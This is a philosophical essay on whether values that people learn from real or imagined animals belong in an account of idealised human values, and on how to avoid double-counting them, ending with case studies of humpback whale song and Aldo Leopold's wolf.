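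The conflict between species may be smaller than it looks. Darwin stressed that the bee's instincts serve its community. If a hive would starve in winter unless it got rid of its males, the children might share our concern for keeping people alive and be applying it in horrible conditions. But this can't explain every conflict, because we can imagine a species whose killings serve no purpose.

People can draw opposite lessons from real species too. Darwin passes on a report of an old, completely blind pelican on a salt lake in Utah that was very fat, so its companions must have been feeding it for a long time. He also writes that some animals drive a wounded companion out of the herd or gore it to death. Someone who watched both might conclude that we should look after the weak or that we should abandon them. So conflicting lessons alone aren't a reason to reject absent species, or we would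 have to reject real ones too. But people can go back to the pelicans and find out more, whereas anyone who dislikes the lesson of an invented species can invent another.

A defender of full information could say that we should admit the experience of living with every possible species without accepting every lesson. An anthropologist can understand why a community thinks revenge is sacred and still oppose revenge. Similarly, an improved person could know all about the hive and reject its duty. This is a good answer for lessons that one can understand from the outside, but it doesn't help if understanding the hive requires growing up in it, because someone who grew up there would already believe in the duty.

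In CEV, disagreement between different extrapolations would count as spread, and Yudkowsky would leave the matter open. He also suggests treating warnings differently from positive instructions. If our distant future selves have an 80% chance of attaching enormous value to cheesecake, for reasons that make no sense to us, that may not be a good reason to fill our lives with cheesecake, but it is probably a good reason not to let anyone destroy all the cheesecake we have. He later decided that rules like this shouldn't be built into the starting procedure, but the idea still helps somewhat with absent species. A faint chance that we would learn to mourn strangers is a poor reason to reorganise our lives around funerals, but it might be a reason not to make such mourning impossible.

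### Too many experiences for one mind

Even if every species taught the same thing, nobody could get to know them all. Sobel notes that he, Velleman, Loeb and Rosati have all questioned whether one person could have a perfect forecast of every life they might lead. In a 1994 article he considered two ways to give an ideal advisor such a forecast. She could live through all the lives in turn, but she would bring memories of the earlier lives into the later ones. Or she could start each life fresh by forgetting the one before, and recover all the memories at the end. But it isn't clear why anyone should trust the preferences of a person who has just remembered thousands of lifetimes at once.

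Rosati argued that what a life is like depends partly on the traits of the person who leads it, and one advisor can't have all the traits that different lives require. Part of what it is like to grow up in the hive is never having known anything else, and an advisor who remembers living with dogs can't experience that. Velleman argued that people can represent the same facts in different ways, which can affect their motives differently. A table of how long dogs wait for their owners might not move someone, while a film about one of the dogs might make him cry. He has the same information in both cases, and it's unclear which reaction should count.

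The order of the experiences can also matter, because people who have the same kinds of experience in a different order may disagree about loyalty. Someone who lives with a dog for ten years and then spends ten years in the hive may be horrified by the killings. Someone who starts in the hive may later find the dog's devotion to one person selfish, because it puts a single friend ahead of the community.

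An advisor might need only the experiences relevant to the choice in front of her. This greatly reduces the number, though somebody still has to decide which ones are relevant. Another option is to imagine many copies of a person, who each get to know different animals and then discuss what they have learned. No single mind would have to hold everything, but the copies would still need a way to settle their disagreements.

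In *On the limits of idealized values*, Carlsmith (2021) doubts that any one idealisation has special authority. He imagines an improved version of himself with a brain the size of a galaxy. Its favourite world is full of complicated patterns of light that compute something he can't understand. When he feels tempted to create a world of happy puppies instead, it tells him this would be an enormous mistake. He can't tell whether it has discovered something precious or has gone badly wrong.

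Carlsmith considers three ways to choose the right procedure. We could say that the person should have full information, but this doesn't tell us how to resolve conflicts between the things they care about. We could use the procedure that the actual person prefers, but they may be torn between several, or prefer a bad one. Or we could use the procedure that their idealised self would prefer, but we need to know which idealised self to ask, because a bad procedure could easily produce a self who approves of it. If brainwashing turned you into someone who cared only about paperclips, you might be very grateful for the brainwashing, and the children of the hive could be equally grateful for their upbringing.

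Different procedures for idealising a person's values may mostly agree. Carlsmith doubts that many idealised versions of him would want to eat as many bricks as possible, so he can be fairly confident that this would be a mistake. But where these versions disagree, he treats them as advisors and thinks he has to choose which to listen to. If he's right, people who draw up an account of idealised values will sometimes have to decide which lessons to admit because they can't discover the answer, and they should say when they have done so.

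### How the reason for idealising decides what to admit

They can make this decision less arbitrary by asking why they wanted to improve people's desires. Enoch (2005), in *Why idealize?*, argued that subjectivists have no good answer. One possible reason, suggested by the watch example, is to help people track independent moral facts. If that is the reason, we should admit whatever experiences make people's judgments more accurate, including experiences of animals that don't exist. But we need a way to find out which experiences do this. We can check a watch against other clocks, whereas the dog owner and a child from the hive would each judge the other's experience by their own values.

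Sobel's reason was that information and experience show people what their options are like. If you want something only because you don't know what it's like, he argues, then in a sense you want what you falsely imagine it to be rather than the thing itself.

Living with a dog can help show what it is like to have someone stay, so on this view we should admit the owner's lesson to the extent that his dog showed him this. Growing up in the hive would show what killing a brother is like for someone raised there, but it would give the rest of us a very inaccurate idea of what killing *our* brothers would be like. This is a reason to reject the bees' duty that doesn't depend on already finding it horrible.

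Without such a reason, the account is open to Enoch's objection to subjectivists who adjust their idealisation until it gives the answers they like. Someone who lets in dogs because they teach loyalty and keeps out the hive because it teaches killing is doing this. That person may be right about loyalty and killing, but the idealisation isn't what makes them right.

Sobel also thinks something can be good for a person who doesn't yet want it, as long as it connects with what they are like. We ask locals which restaurants are good because they know more than we do and we expect their tastes to be like ours. A dog owner could advise people in a dogless world on much the same basis, because they share his need for company even though they have never met a dog. Someone raised in the hive also knows things we don't, but we have less reason to expect our reactions to match theirs.

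On Sobel's view, we can learn what mourning a stranger is like by going to a stranger's funeral, so we don't need the animal that mourns strangers to teach us. If the animal would instead make us care about something new, Sobel's reason for idealising doesn't support admitting its lesson.

Enoch replied in *Idealizing Still Not Off the Hook* that theories of this kind still give some of our responses more authority than others. Dale Dorsey argues that both critics and defenders of idealisation have overlooked that it can serve quite different purposes in a subjectivist theory. This matters when borrowing a list of improvements from an existing theory, because a list designed to make people accurate judges of moral facts could include experiences that have no place in a theory about what each person really wants.

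### Realists, subjectivists and constructivists

Moral realists can admit loyalty in a world that never had dogs, because its value doesn't depend on anyone's having learned it. They can say that the children of the hive are wrong, or that the killing is right in the hive because everyone would otherwise starve. They still have to explain to Street why our experience should have led us closer to the truth than theirs did. For loyalty, the dog owner can give part of an answer by pointing to how much a ruined friend needs company, which anyone can check without a dog. But this will convince only someone who cares about the friend's needs, and Street would ask where that concern came from.

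An idealising subjectivist has to ask what the people in question would want after an acceptable process of improvement. For us, the answer could include loyalty and exclude the bees' duty. People who grew up in the hive could have different idealised values. If the order of someone's experiences changes what they would end up wanting, there may be no settled answer to what they value. A subjectivist could still admit the values that nearly every reasonable order would lead to.

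Constructivists think that values come from the point of view of people who already value things, and that people find out what they are committed to by thinking consistently. Street, a constructivist, thinks that different starting points can lead to different values. On her view, someone from the hive could in principle think everything through and still have reason to kill her brothers. Christine Korsgaard, another constructivist, argues that anyone who can reflect on their reasons is committed to valuing humanity, in other people as well as themselves. She could therefore agree with Sidgwick that a superior bee would find a milder solution. Either kind of constructivist can admit a lesson from an animal, real or imagined, if it fits the learner's other commitments after reflection.

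This is more complicated for a group. In *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence*, Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2024) criticise the idea that a society has a hidden goal that everyone's better self would endorse. They think societies work because they have ways of settling conflicts between people who want different things. If they are right, improved people might never agree on whether to admit what dog owners have learned, and an account of the group's values might have to include that disagreement.

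### Values that people owe to an accident

The dog owner might doubt his lesson when he realises how easily he could have missed it. If he had been allergic to dogs, or if a few wolves had behaved differently thousands of years ago, he might not believe that he should stay with his friends. It can seem wrong for an account of what people would want at their best to include a value that depends on such accidents.

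Philosophers have discussed this worry about beliefs in general. G. A. Cohen noticed that philosophers who had studied at Oxford when he did tended to accept a distinction between truths of meaning and truths of fact, while those who had studied at Harvard tended to reject it. He accepted the distinction himself, but suspected that he would have rejected it if he had gone to Harvard. Roger White argued in his 2010 paper *You Just Believe That Because…* that discoveries like this are less of a threat than they seem. They may be disturbing partly because they remind us that other capable people disagree with us, which we would have to take seriously however we came to our beliefs.

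Katia Vavova's *Irrelevant Influences* (2018) gives a useful test, on which people should lose confidence in a belief to the extent that learning about its origin gives them good reason, that doesn't rely on the belief itself, to think they are mistaken. By this test, the owner needn't lose confidence in the lesson merely because they might never have had a dog. People learn plenty of true things by chance, such as by missing a train or talking to a stranger.

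Other facts about how he learned his lesson could give him reason to doubt it. Suppose that if he had owned an aloof cat, he would have decided that nobody should ever depend on anyone. This would suggest that he approves of whatever his pet does, and that he should be less confident about loyalty. Carlsmith considers a similar idea, that an influence is suspect if it could convince you of anything. He points out that this would count against some ordinary attachments too. People usually love the town they grew up in, and would have loved another if they had grown up there. There is nothing wrong with that, though it would be a mistake to conclude that everyone else should love your town too.

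Vavova's test is harder to apply to morality as a whole. The owner can set aside his belief about loyalty and use his other moral beliefs to check it. If he sets aside all the values he got from evolution and history, he has nothing left to check with, and so no independent reason to think he is either right or wrong.

The worry about accident also applies to people who lack the value. Someone in a dogless world is indifferent to ruined friends partly because wolves there never became dogs. If an accident makes the dog owner's loyalty suspect, it should make this person's indifference suspect too. So accident is not a general reason to leave out what people learned from animals.

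### Four rules for admission

The table compares four rules that someone could adopt. "In" means that a lesson enters the account, whatever weight it later gets.

| Rule | Loyalty, learned from dogs | Loyalty, if dogs had never existed | The bees' duty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Admit everything that some possible contact would teach | In | In | In, along with its opposite |
| Admit only lessons from actual contact | In | Out, unless people learned it elsewhere | Out |
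| Admit what people can justify without the source | In, as far as they can give reasons for it | The same | Out, unless the hive would otherwise starve |
| Admit what actual people would endorse on learning how the learner acquired it | Probably in | Probably in if we ask people in our world, uncertain if we ask people in the dogless one | Out |

If we admit every lesson from animals, we can't miss an insight, but the account will include both a duty to kill our brothers and a duty never to harm them. We would need another rule to choose between the two, and the choice would depend entirely on that rule.

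If we admit only lessons from actual contact, we have some evidence of what people learned. This rule also fits Yudkowsky's reason for including the company we predictably keep. But contact isn't enough to make a lesson good. A beekeeper might watch worker bees throw out the males before winter and conclude that society should get rid of people who don't work. The rule also makes admission depend on accidents unrelated to the lesson's merit. If two people believe the same thing about friendship for the same reasons, it seems odd to admit the belief for the one who met a dog and not for the one who only imagined one.

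The rule about justification is better in both respects. We can ask the beekeeper why people who don't work should lose their place in society, and "bees do it" is not an answer. The dog owner can explain that a friend who has lost everything needs company more than ever, and that he would want the same for himself. These reasons would be just as good if his dog had never existed. The rule shouldn't require a further reason for everything, though, because the explanation of any value has to stop somewhere. If the dog owner can't say why a friend's need matters, it should be enough that the lesson fits with his other considered values.

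The hard case for this rule is a lesson that only experience can convey. L. A. Paul's 2014 book *Transformative Experience* discusses such experiences. Some teach you something you couldn't have learned any other way, as tasting durian for the first time does. Others change what you care about most, and having a child can do both. Paul also imagines choosing whether to become a vampire. Your friends who have done it say that they love it and that you can't understand until you try, so you can't work out beforehand what it would be worth to you.

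Perhaps some of what the dog owner learned is like this. He can give his reasons for staying with a friend, and a neighbour who has never had a dog can agree with all of them but still not grasp how much it matters to have somebody there. If we admit only what the owner can justify to the neighbour, we admit the principle but leave out his understanding of how much it matters, which may be more important.

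Another experience, such as being ill and having a sister visit every day, might teach the neighbour the same thing. In that case the lesson doesn't need the dog, and the rule can admit it. The neighbour might also trust the owner because he has been right about similar things before. But in a dogless world there would be no owners to trust, and perhaps only a dog can teach some lessons. The rule about justification would leave these out even if they were insights. We can't simply make an exception for them, because the children of the hive would also tell us that we'd understand their duty if we had grown up there.

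The rule about endorsement can treat these cases differently because it asks people to judge how someone acquired a value, even if they can't fully appreciate the value themselves. The neighbour knows that the owner was an adult with other relationships, that he could have given the dog away, and that plenty of people live with dogs without reaching strange conclusions. She can reasonably accept this as a way of learning something. The children in the hive have never known anything else and had no chance to disagree, so most people would not accept their upbringing as a good way to learn whether to kill one's brother.

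When deciding whether to admit a lesson, it's important to ask people who haven't yet gone through the process that teaches it. Carlsmith imagines an altruist who learns that reading a certain novel would turn her into an egoist, though the novel contains no false statements or errors of logic. She sees this change as brainwashing, but after reading the novel she would see it as insight. If we ask her only afterwards, we will admit almost any effective form of persuasion, but if we ask her only beforehand, she may reject something true because she doesn't like where it leads.

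People can also have bad reasons for rejecting a way of learning. A slaveholder might refuse to accept anything his son had learned from a friendship with an enslaved man. We could correct the slaveholder's false beliefs before asking him, as Brandt would, but he might still refuse. We could improve him further, but then we would again face Carlsmith's question about which improvements to make.

No rule here works perfectly, but the last two work fairly well together. We can first ask whether people can justify the lesson without the animal. If they can, it should go in, whether the animal was a dog, a mouse in a fable or something nobody has thought of yet. If they can't, we can ask whether people who know how the learner acquired the lesson would accept that as a good way to learn. A lesson that fails both tests should stay out unless someone finds a better argument for it.

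We can therefore already consider the most obvious lesson from the animal that mourns strangers, which is that nobody should die unmourned. Someone could argue for this by pointing out that every stranger was once important to somebody, or at least should have been. If we find the argument convincing, we can admit the value without deciding anything about the animal. If the animal would also have taught us something that we can't put into words, we don't know what we would be admitting and have no way to find out.

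## Counting an admitted lesson once

Suppose the dog owner's lesson has passed the tests for admission, so the account now includes the value of staying with a ruined friend. Then his neighbour reports that she learned the same thing from a horse, and his cousin says he learned it from an elephant. The account should still list the value once and give it the same weight, because the friend needs company no more than before.

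### Importance, confidence and credit

The *importance* of a value is how much it matters, which we can judge by what people at their best would give up for it. Our *confidence* in a value is how likely we think it is to belong in the account. The *credit* a species deserves is how much it contributed to people holding the value.

How sure someone is of a value, how much it matters, and how much credit animals deserve for it can vary independently. The owner may be certain that it's good to greet his neighbours by name, though it matters little. He may also doubt that we owe anything to the dead, yet think it would matter a great deal if we did. Dogs may deserve nearly all the credit for people's fondness for throwing sticks and none for people's belief in keeping promises, even though keeping promises matters more.

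The neighbour's horse can raise our confidence that loyalty belongs in the account, but it doesn't make loyalty more important. An animal that teaches something further is an exception. If the cousin's elephant stood beside a dying companion that no longer noticed it, the cousin might conclude that staying matters even when your friend doesn't know you are there. That extends the original lesson, and we can ask separately how much the extension matters.

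### How far several animals can raise confidence

Suppose we start at even odds that a value belongs in the account. A source favours the value 3 to 1 if we would be three times as likely to hear the source's report when the value belongs as when it doesn't. If the owner, the neighbour and the cousin each favour it 3 to 1 and their reports are independent, we multiply the three ratios, and the odds become 27 to 1, a probability of about 96%.

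Now suppose all three had read the same magazine article about faithful animals and used it to interpret their own animals. Once we have heard from one of them, the other two tell us nothing new, so the odds are only 3 to 1, or a probability of 75%.

Usually we don't know whether three sources are independent or all repeat one interpretation. Suppose these possibilities are equally likely, and each source would endorse the value with a probability of 75% if it belongs and 25% if it doesn't. If all three endorse it, the odds that it belongs are about 4.4 to 1, a probability of 82%. This is much closer to the 75% we would get if the sources repeated one interpretation than to the 96% we would get if they were independent, because unanimous agreement is more likely when they share an interpretation. Their agreement should therefore raise our estimate that they share one from 50% to about 70%.

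More confidence in a value can make it count for more in a decision, but only up to a limit. Suppose we give loyalty an importance of 10 and multiply that by our confidence in it. Loyalty counts for 7.5 at 75% confidence and 9.6 at 96%, and it can never count for more than 10, however many animals teach it. But someone who counts it twice, once under dogs and again under horses, gets 15 at 75% confidence. Philosophers disagree about whether to multiply importance by confidence, but the example shows why loyalty should still be counted as one value when a second animal teaches it.

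One folktale can look like several sources when it is retold with different animals. In the Indian version, a woman comes home to find her pet mongoose with blood on its mouth. She thinks it has eaten her baby and kills it, then finds the baby safe beside a dead snake. *Llewellyn and His Dog Gellert* (Ashliman, 1998) collects versions in which the animal is a mongoose, a dog or a greyhound. In the Welsh version, Prince Llywelyn kills his hound Gelert, who had just saved his child from a wolf. A local hotel owner created Gelert's grave in the late eighteenth century to attract tourists. Anyone who cites these tales to show that mongooses, dogs and greyhounds each teach faithfulness is counting one story three times.

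### Why animals are seldom independent

Even when the animals are real and the stories are separate, the animals may agree because they are related. In *Mammalian Value Systems*, a short paper on AI safety, Sarma and Hay (2016) suggest that human values combine mammalian values, human cognition, and several thousand years of social and cultural change. For the mammalian part, they draw on Panksepp and Biven, who describe seven emotional systems that mammals share: seeking, rage, fear, lust, care, panic or grief, and play. The grief system becomes active when a young animal loses contact with its caregiver. It drives animals to seek company, which stimulates the care system.

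If this is right, a dog that waits at the door and a horse that calls for its stablemate may both be acting on versions of one inherited system. The owner and his neighbour have versions of it too, which helps explain why the animals move them. The horse therefore adds much less to our confidence than an independent source would.

This isn't a reason to doubt loyalty. If an account starts from what people are disposed to care about, an inherited need for company is part of the evidence that loyalty belongs in it. But people already have that evidence from their own need for company, so finding the same need in another mammal mostly repeats it.

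Shared ancestry also explains only part of the lesson. The grief system might explain why a dog misses its owner, but not why someone should stay with a friend who has become a burden. Sarma and Hay call their division of human values informal and acknowledge that the sciences it relies on have competing theories.

*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (Heylighen, 2026) gives a reason to be careful about a loyal bird's example too, even though the bird is only distantly related to us and so might seem to be better evidence. Heylighen traces values to what Donald Campbell called *vicarious selectors*, internal mechanisms that reject a bad option before it can kill the animal. For example, an animal that spits out a bitter berry may avoid being poisoned. Heylighen thinks much of our sense of fairness, beauty and safety also goes back to instincts so old that we can't fully explain where that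 sense came from.

On this view, distantly related species could develop similar selectors because they faced similar dangers. Geese and dogs might both stay near their companions because those that wandered off got eaten. Their agreement would be good evidence that staying close helps animals survive, but weaker evidence about what people owe their friends. The selectors are also sometimes wrong, as when a poisonous fruit tastes sweet.

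The animals usually share a human observer as well. Heylighen notes that people infer minds so readily that they attribute intentions even to rivers and thunderstorms. Evolutionary psychologists explain that it is safer to imagine an enemy than to overlook a real one. Someone who tends to see devotion everywhere will find it in a dog, a horse and a goose, but all three reports depend on that one person's judgment.

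People also choose which animals to watch. Sarma and Hay cite the millions of YouTube views for videos of "unlikely animal friends" to illustrate how much we share with other mammals, and they may well be right that the videos show this. But viewers pick the touching clips, and few people upload the hours in which the animals ignored each other. The videos' popularity is therefore better evidence about the viewers than about how often animals make friends.

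Experiments can share a weakness too. Ritov and colleagues found that animals refuse food more often when better food is visible, regardless of who gets it. If researchers tested ten species with the same task, this effect could make all ten appear to object to unfairness.

The best second source for the owner's lesson may be a person, such as a nurse who has sat with abandoned patients. She can ask them what her company meant, and they can tell her if she was wrong about it. She isn't a fully independent source, because she shares the owner's mammalian inheritance, but she doesn't depend on his reading of a dog.

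### How much credit a species deserves

We could estimate a species' credit for a value by comparing histories with and without that species. As an invented example, suppose a modeller simulates 100 histories with dogs and 100 without, and works out what people in each would endorse after reflection. They endorse loyalty to a ruined friend in 88 histories with dogs and 80 without. They endorse the idea that everyone who comes home deserves a joyful greeting in 70 histories with dogs and 5 without.

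In this model, dogs add 8 histories for loyalty and 65 for the greeting, because people mostly discover loyalty without dogs but hardly ever discover the greeting without them. If someone deciding what experience to give idealised people leaves out dogs, those people will probably still discover loyalty but miss the greeting.

The larger difference doesn't show that the greeting matters more than loyalty or is more likely to be right. Dogs might lead people to value joyful greetings by showing them how good it is to be welcomed, or by making them sentimental, and the count would be the same either way. The 80 dogless histories are some evidence that loyalty doesn't depend on one accident. That should encourage a subjectivist who wants to admit the values that nearly every reasonable path leads to, but it doesn't show how much loyalty matters.

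We also can't tell from the difference how many histories the dogs changed. They may have brought loyalty to 8 histories and taken it from none, or brought it to 20 and taken it from 12, where people devoted themselves to their pets and neglected their friends. The totals would be 88 and 80 in either case.

*Probabilities of Causation* (2013) distinguishes quantities that a single difference conflates. The *probability of necessity* is the chance that the effect would not have occurred without the cause, given that both occurred. Lawyers ask about this when they ask whether a person would have fallen ill without exposure to a chemical. The *probability of sufficiency* is the chance that adding the cause would have produced the effect, given that neither occurred. According to *Bounding Probabilities of Causation with Partial Causal Diagrams* (2026), Tian and Pearl worked out in 2000 how tightly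 data can limit these quantities without further assumptions about the causes.

The table applies this to the invented totals, assuming that the two sets of histories differ only because of the dogs.

| | Loyalty | Joyful greeting |
|---|---|---|
| Histories with dogs where people endorse it | 88 of 100 | 70 of 100 |
| Histories without dogs where people endorse it | 80 of 100 | 5 of 100 |
| Histories where people have the value with dogs but would lack it without them | 8 to 20 | 65 to 70 |
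| Necessity: where people have both dogs and the value, the chance that they would lack the value without dogs | 9% to 23% | 93% to 100% |
| Sufficiency: where people have neither, the chance that dogs would give them the value | 40% to 100% | 68% to 74% |

People in this model rarely need dogs to learn loyalty. But when they would otherwise miss it, they learn it from dogs at least 40% of the time, which is hard to see from a difference of 8 histories. If the modeller runs each history twice, once with dogs and once without, she can count the changes directly, without needing the ranges.

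The results also depend heavily on which histories she includes. Suppose people without dogs come to value joyful greetings only if they keep some other excitable animal, and this happens in 5 of her 100 dogless histories. A colleague thinks that people without dogs would usually have tamed something else, so he includes 60 such histories. The dogs' contribution falls from 65 histories to 10, even though the two modellers agree completely about how dogs affect people. There is no neutral set of possible histories, so the modellers should say what they kept fixed and show how the result changes under other reasonable choices.

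Treating the 88 histories as 88 independent pieces of evidence for loyalty would also be a mistake. The modeller wrote the rules that determine when people come to endorse a value, so every run relies on her assumptions. If those assumptions are wrong, more runs won't correct the error.

### When two species would each have been enough

Suppose a village has dogs and horses, and either species alone would have taught people loyalty. Without one, the villagers would still have learned it from the other. If a species deserves credit only when people would have lacked the value without it, then neither deserves any, even though the villagers did learn loyalty from animals.

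Chockler and Halpern, in *Responsibility and Blame*, find the same problem in an election that someone wins 11–0. No single vote made a difference, but it would be odd to say that nobody's vote contributed. They define a voter's degree of responsibility as 1/(N+1), where N is the smallest number of other changes needed to make that person's vote decisive. In the 11–0 election, five other voters would have to switch sides, so each voter's degree of responsibility is 1/6. If the result had been 6–5, each of the six winning votes would have been decisive, and each of those voters would have a degree of responsibility of 1.

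In the village, removing only the horses would make the dogs decisive, and vice versa, so each species gets 1/2. This assumes that both actually contributed. In another of Chockler and Halpern's examples, Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle. Suzy's rock hits first and breaks it, but Billy's would have broken it a moment later. Suzy gets 1/2 and Billy gets 0. Likewise, if the villagers had already learned loyalty from dogs when the first horse arrived, the dogs would get 1/2 and the horses 0. The horses might still have made people more confident of what they had learned.

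Sometimes nobody knows which animal taught a lesson. Chockler and Halpern imagine ten marksmen who fire at a prisoner. Only one has live bullets, and none of them knows which one. The man with the live bullets is fully responsible for the death, but each marksman bears 1/10 of the blame, his expected responsibility given what he knew. Similarly, a woman who learned loyalty from exactly one of her ten childhood pets, but has no idea which, could give each an expected credit of 1/10.

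These scores don't have to add up to 1. The scores of the six winning votes in the 6–5 election total 6, and those of the eleven votes in the 11–0 election total a little less than 2. So we shouldn't use them to divide a value among its teachers. If half the importance of loyalty belonged to the horses, loyalty would matter half as much once people forgot about horses, which makes no sense.

Some evidence suggests that the formula matches how people think about credit. *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017) describes a study by Gerstenberg and Lagnado in which groups played a triangle-counting game and participants rated each player's responsibility for the result. A model based on Chockler and Halpern's definition predicted the ratings better than a simple counterfactual test did. This shows how people assign responsibility, but not that they are right to assign it that way.

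### Forbidding and directing

We may also be unsure what a lesson would be, especially when nobody has met the animal. Yudkowsky proposed three measures for this kind of problem, which he called ad hoc and expected to replace. *Spread* is how widely the extrapolation varies over different outcomes. *Distance* is how far the result is from what you would accept now, and it also depends on how firm the steps of the extrapolation were. *Muddle* is self-contradiction, as when you wouldn't want a banana if you got one tomorrow but would complain if you didn't.

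He uses these measures in his rule, illustrated earlier by the cheesecake, that an uncertain extrapolation should have more power to forbid than to direct. As spread, muddle and distance increase, "do this" should lose force faster than "don't do that". It should also take less agreement to rule out something narrow than to steer humanity towards something narrow.

Yudkowsky left the rule out of the starting procedure because he thought it might make the programmers' first version too hard to change. This concern matters less to someone who only wants to know how much to trust a doubtful lesson.

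He means agreement among people, which grows as more of them share a wish, feel more strongly about it, and become more settled in their views. In Arbital's account, CEV likewise acts only to the extent that most existing humans, once extrapolated, would predictably want the same things. A woman who learned loyalty from a dog and a horse still counts as one person who values loyalty, though the horse can strengthen her conviction.

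Spread, muddle and distance can all count against the animal that mourns strangers. There would be spread because the elephant-like version and the wailing bird would teach us different things about grief. There could be muddle because someone who lived beside such an animal might resent every stranger's funeral they attended and feel guilty about every one they missed. The distance depends on the lesson. Many people would readily accept that nobody should die unmourned once they heard the argument for it, but a conviction that made sense only to someone who had listened to the wailing for years would be very far from us.

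If the argument convinces us, we should give full weight to nobody dying unmourned, but count it only once. The animal's behaviour shouldn't make us more confident that this matters, because whoever invented the animal also chose how it behaves. The conviction we can't explain shouldn't lead us to take any action. At most, it might give us a little more reason not to destroy, say, the only records of who lies in a city's unmarked graves.

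Even this modest power to forbid needs limits, because anyone can invent an animal to object to anything. If one imaginary species would leave us horrified by burial and another by bodies left unburied, and each had a veto, we could neither bury the dead nor leave them unburied. When we have no reason to trust one imaginary warning over its opposite, the two cancel out, leaving only the ordinary advice to keep our options open.

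People can also disguise an instruction as a prohibition. "Never let a stranger go unmourned" sounds like a warning, but it rules out almost every way people now live, so it needs as much support as an instruction to mourn every stranger.

### Signs that someone has miscounted

Most of these mistakes are easy to see once an account is written out, and one can look for them without settling any deeper dispute about value:

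- The same value appears under two species. Merge the entries and see whether anything is missing. Sometimes something is, since a dog's loyalty to one person and an elephant's loyalty to its herd may be different values with the same name.
- A species has a vote because it taught people something. The owner's wishes already include what he learned from his dog, so a vote for the dog on those grounds counts the lesson again.
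- A value gains weight when zoologists split one species into two, or when someone tells an old story about a new animal.
- A general value and one of its applications both carry full weight, as when an account lists staying with a ruined friend and also visiting him in hospital.
- A number from a model of credit turns up as a measure of importance, so that joyful greetings outweigh loyalty by 65 to 8.
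- A value has disappeared because each of its teachers was dispensable. In the village with dogs and horses, someone could strike out loyalty under dogs because horses would have taught it, then strike it out under horses because dogs would have.

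## Four cases taken through every step

The dog owner's story is invented and tidy. Lessons from real animals come with uncertain dates and several possible causes, and the people who report them often have something at stake. The humpback whale, a wolf that Aldo Leopold shot in 1909 and Steller's sea cow are therefore a harder test of the five decisions. The last case is an invented marmot, which shows how much the person inventing a case can settle in advance.

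### The humpback whale's song

*Songs of Humpback Whales* (Payne and McVay, 1971) reported that humpbacks make a varied series of sounds for 7 to 30 minutes, then repeat the whole series with considerable precision, and it called each series a song. The biologist Roger Payne had released a record of the sounds in 1970. According to WGBH's *Recordings That Made Waves* (2014), he spent as much time over two years distributing the recordings as studying them. The singer Judy Collins sang with the whales on an album that, according to The World's *How Pop Music Helped Save the Whales* (2018), went gold and introduced millions of people to whale song. In 1982 the International Whaling Commission, through which governments regulate whaling, voted to suspend commercial whaling from 1986.

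Whales were objects of concern because campaigners wanted to stop the killing, though nobody proposed giving whales a vote. They were also a source of insight if their song led people to value something they hadn't valued before.

Two values are easy to confuse here. One is *restraint*, the view that whalers shouldn't kill whales faster than whales can breed. The other is *reverence*, the view that people shouldn't turn whales into products, however many there are. Payne expressed reverence when he asked, "Do you make cat food out of composer-poets?"

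The song did little to stop the hunting of humpbacks. WGBH reports that the commission halted commercial hunting of them in 1965 because so few were left, and that whalers might have resumed once numbers recovered. The record went on sale five years after the halt.

The song probably did more for reverence. In National Geographic's *These unearthly whale songs helped save humpbacks from extinction*, Payne describes a night at sea off Bermuda when he listened to the whales until morning. He thought about how the oceans had once carried these calls and how silent many of the whales' old haunts had become. He could have learned from catch statistics that whales were scarce, but hearing them made him notice the silence, much as Bobby's greeting made the prisoners notice what everyone else was withholding.

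But "composer-poets" needs checking against the facts. Technically, even a cricket's repeated sound is a song, though WGBH calls the humpback's perhaps the most complex of any animal. Only male humpbacks are known to sing, mostly in the breeding season, so the song probably has something to do with mating. Someone who opposed whaling only because whales are artists would have to reconsider, and would never have had a reason to spare the whales that don't sing. Most people who loved the record would presumably still object to killing whales for cat food, since they can point out that a harpooned whale suffers even if it isn't an artist.

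It's hard to say how much of the change in values came from the song, because the record, the collapse in whale numbers and the campaign came close together. WCS Archives' *1970s Whale Songs Continue to Echo Today* says the songs certainly influenced supporters of the US Marine Mammal Protection Act of 1972 and calls them an invaluable publicity tool. That is plausible, since Payne and McVay played the recordings to members of Congress, but the society behind the archive once employed Payne. George Lipsitz, a professor of American studies, told The World that animal rights were not the campaign's only motivation.

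Sources disagree about when the United States banned commercial whaling. e-flux's *Minor Listening, Major Influence*, which credits the record with starting the "Save the Whales" campaign, gives 1982, while The World gives 1972. Depending on the date, the record had either two or twelve years to change American minds before the ban.

The international vote is also a poor measure of what people valued. The commission promised to review the suspension using better estimates of whale numbers, so a delegate who cared only about restraint could vote for it. Many countries that hunted no whales had joined the commission in the years before the vote, so part of the new majority came from new members rather than old ones that had changed their minds. People's reaction to the recovery of whale populations would be a better test. Many humpback populations have grown a great deal since the 1960s, and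 someone who cared only about restraint should now be willing to let whalers take a few.

The useful counterfactual removes the recordings but keeps the whales, the whalers and the campaigners. The 1965 halt would still have happened, because it came first. The 1982 vote would probably have happened in some form too, since neither the collapse in whale numbers nor the arrival of new members depended on the recordings. Reverence for whales might have spread more slowly, through films and whale-watching trips, and some listeners may well never have felt it without the song. Nobody has the evidence to quantify the song's effect on either the vote or the reverence.

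If we admit only lessons from actual contact, reverence qualifies only if a recording counts as contact, because most of the listeners never met a whale. Without the recordings, it would be excluded unless people had learned it some other way. If we instead ask whether people can justify the value without the song, reverence qualifies with or without the recordings, because of what whales suffer. Reasonable judges could still disagree about whether the song's beauty is a further reason to spare humpbacks in particular or only got people to listen to a reason that covers every whale.

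The record's popularity shouldn't raise anyone's confidence very much. Capitol Records reissued it, National Geographic distributed it as a flexible disc, and NASA put excerpts on the Voyager spacecraft, but these are all copies of the same recordings. Reverence for whales is at most one entry in the account, and it may not need its own if the account already includes the view that people shouldn't kill animals for trivial products.

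### Leopold's wolf and the Kaibab deer

Aldo Leopold was an American forester whose writing helped found modern conservation. In *Thinking Like a Mountain* (1949), he describes eating lunch on a cliff above a river and seeing what he took for a doe wading across. It was a wolf, and half a dozen grown pups ran out to greet her. He and his companion emptied their rifles into the pack. They reached her before she died, and Leopold saw "a fierce green fire dying in her eyes". He had believed that fewer wolves meant more deer, and that no wolves would mean a hunters' paradise. After seeing the fire die, he writes, he sensed that neither the wolf nor the mountain agreed.

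Over the following decades, he saw state after state get rid of its wolves. He watched deer strip the mountains of every bush and seedling they could reach and then starve. He concluded that a mountain fears its deer as deer fear wolves, and perhaps with better reason, because a buck killed by wolves can be replaced in two or three years, while an overgrazed range may take as many decades to recover.

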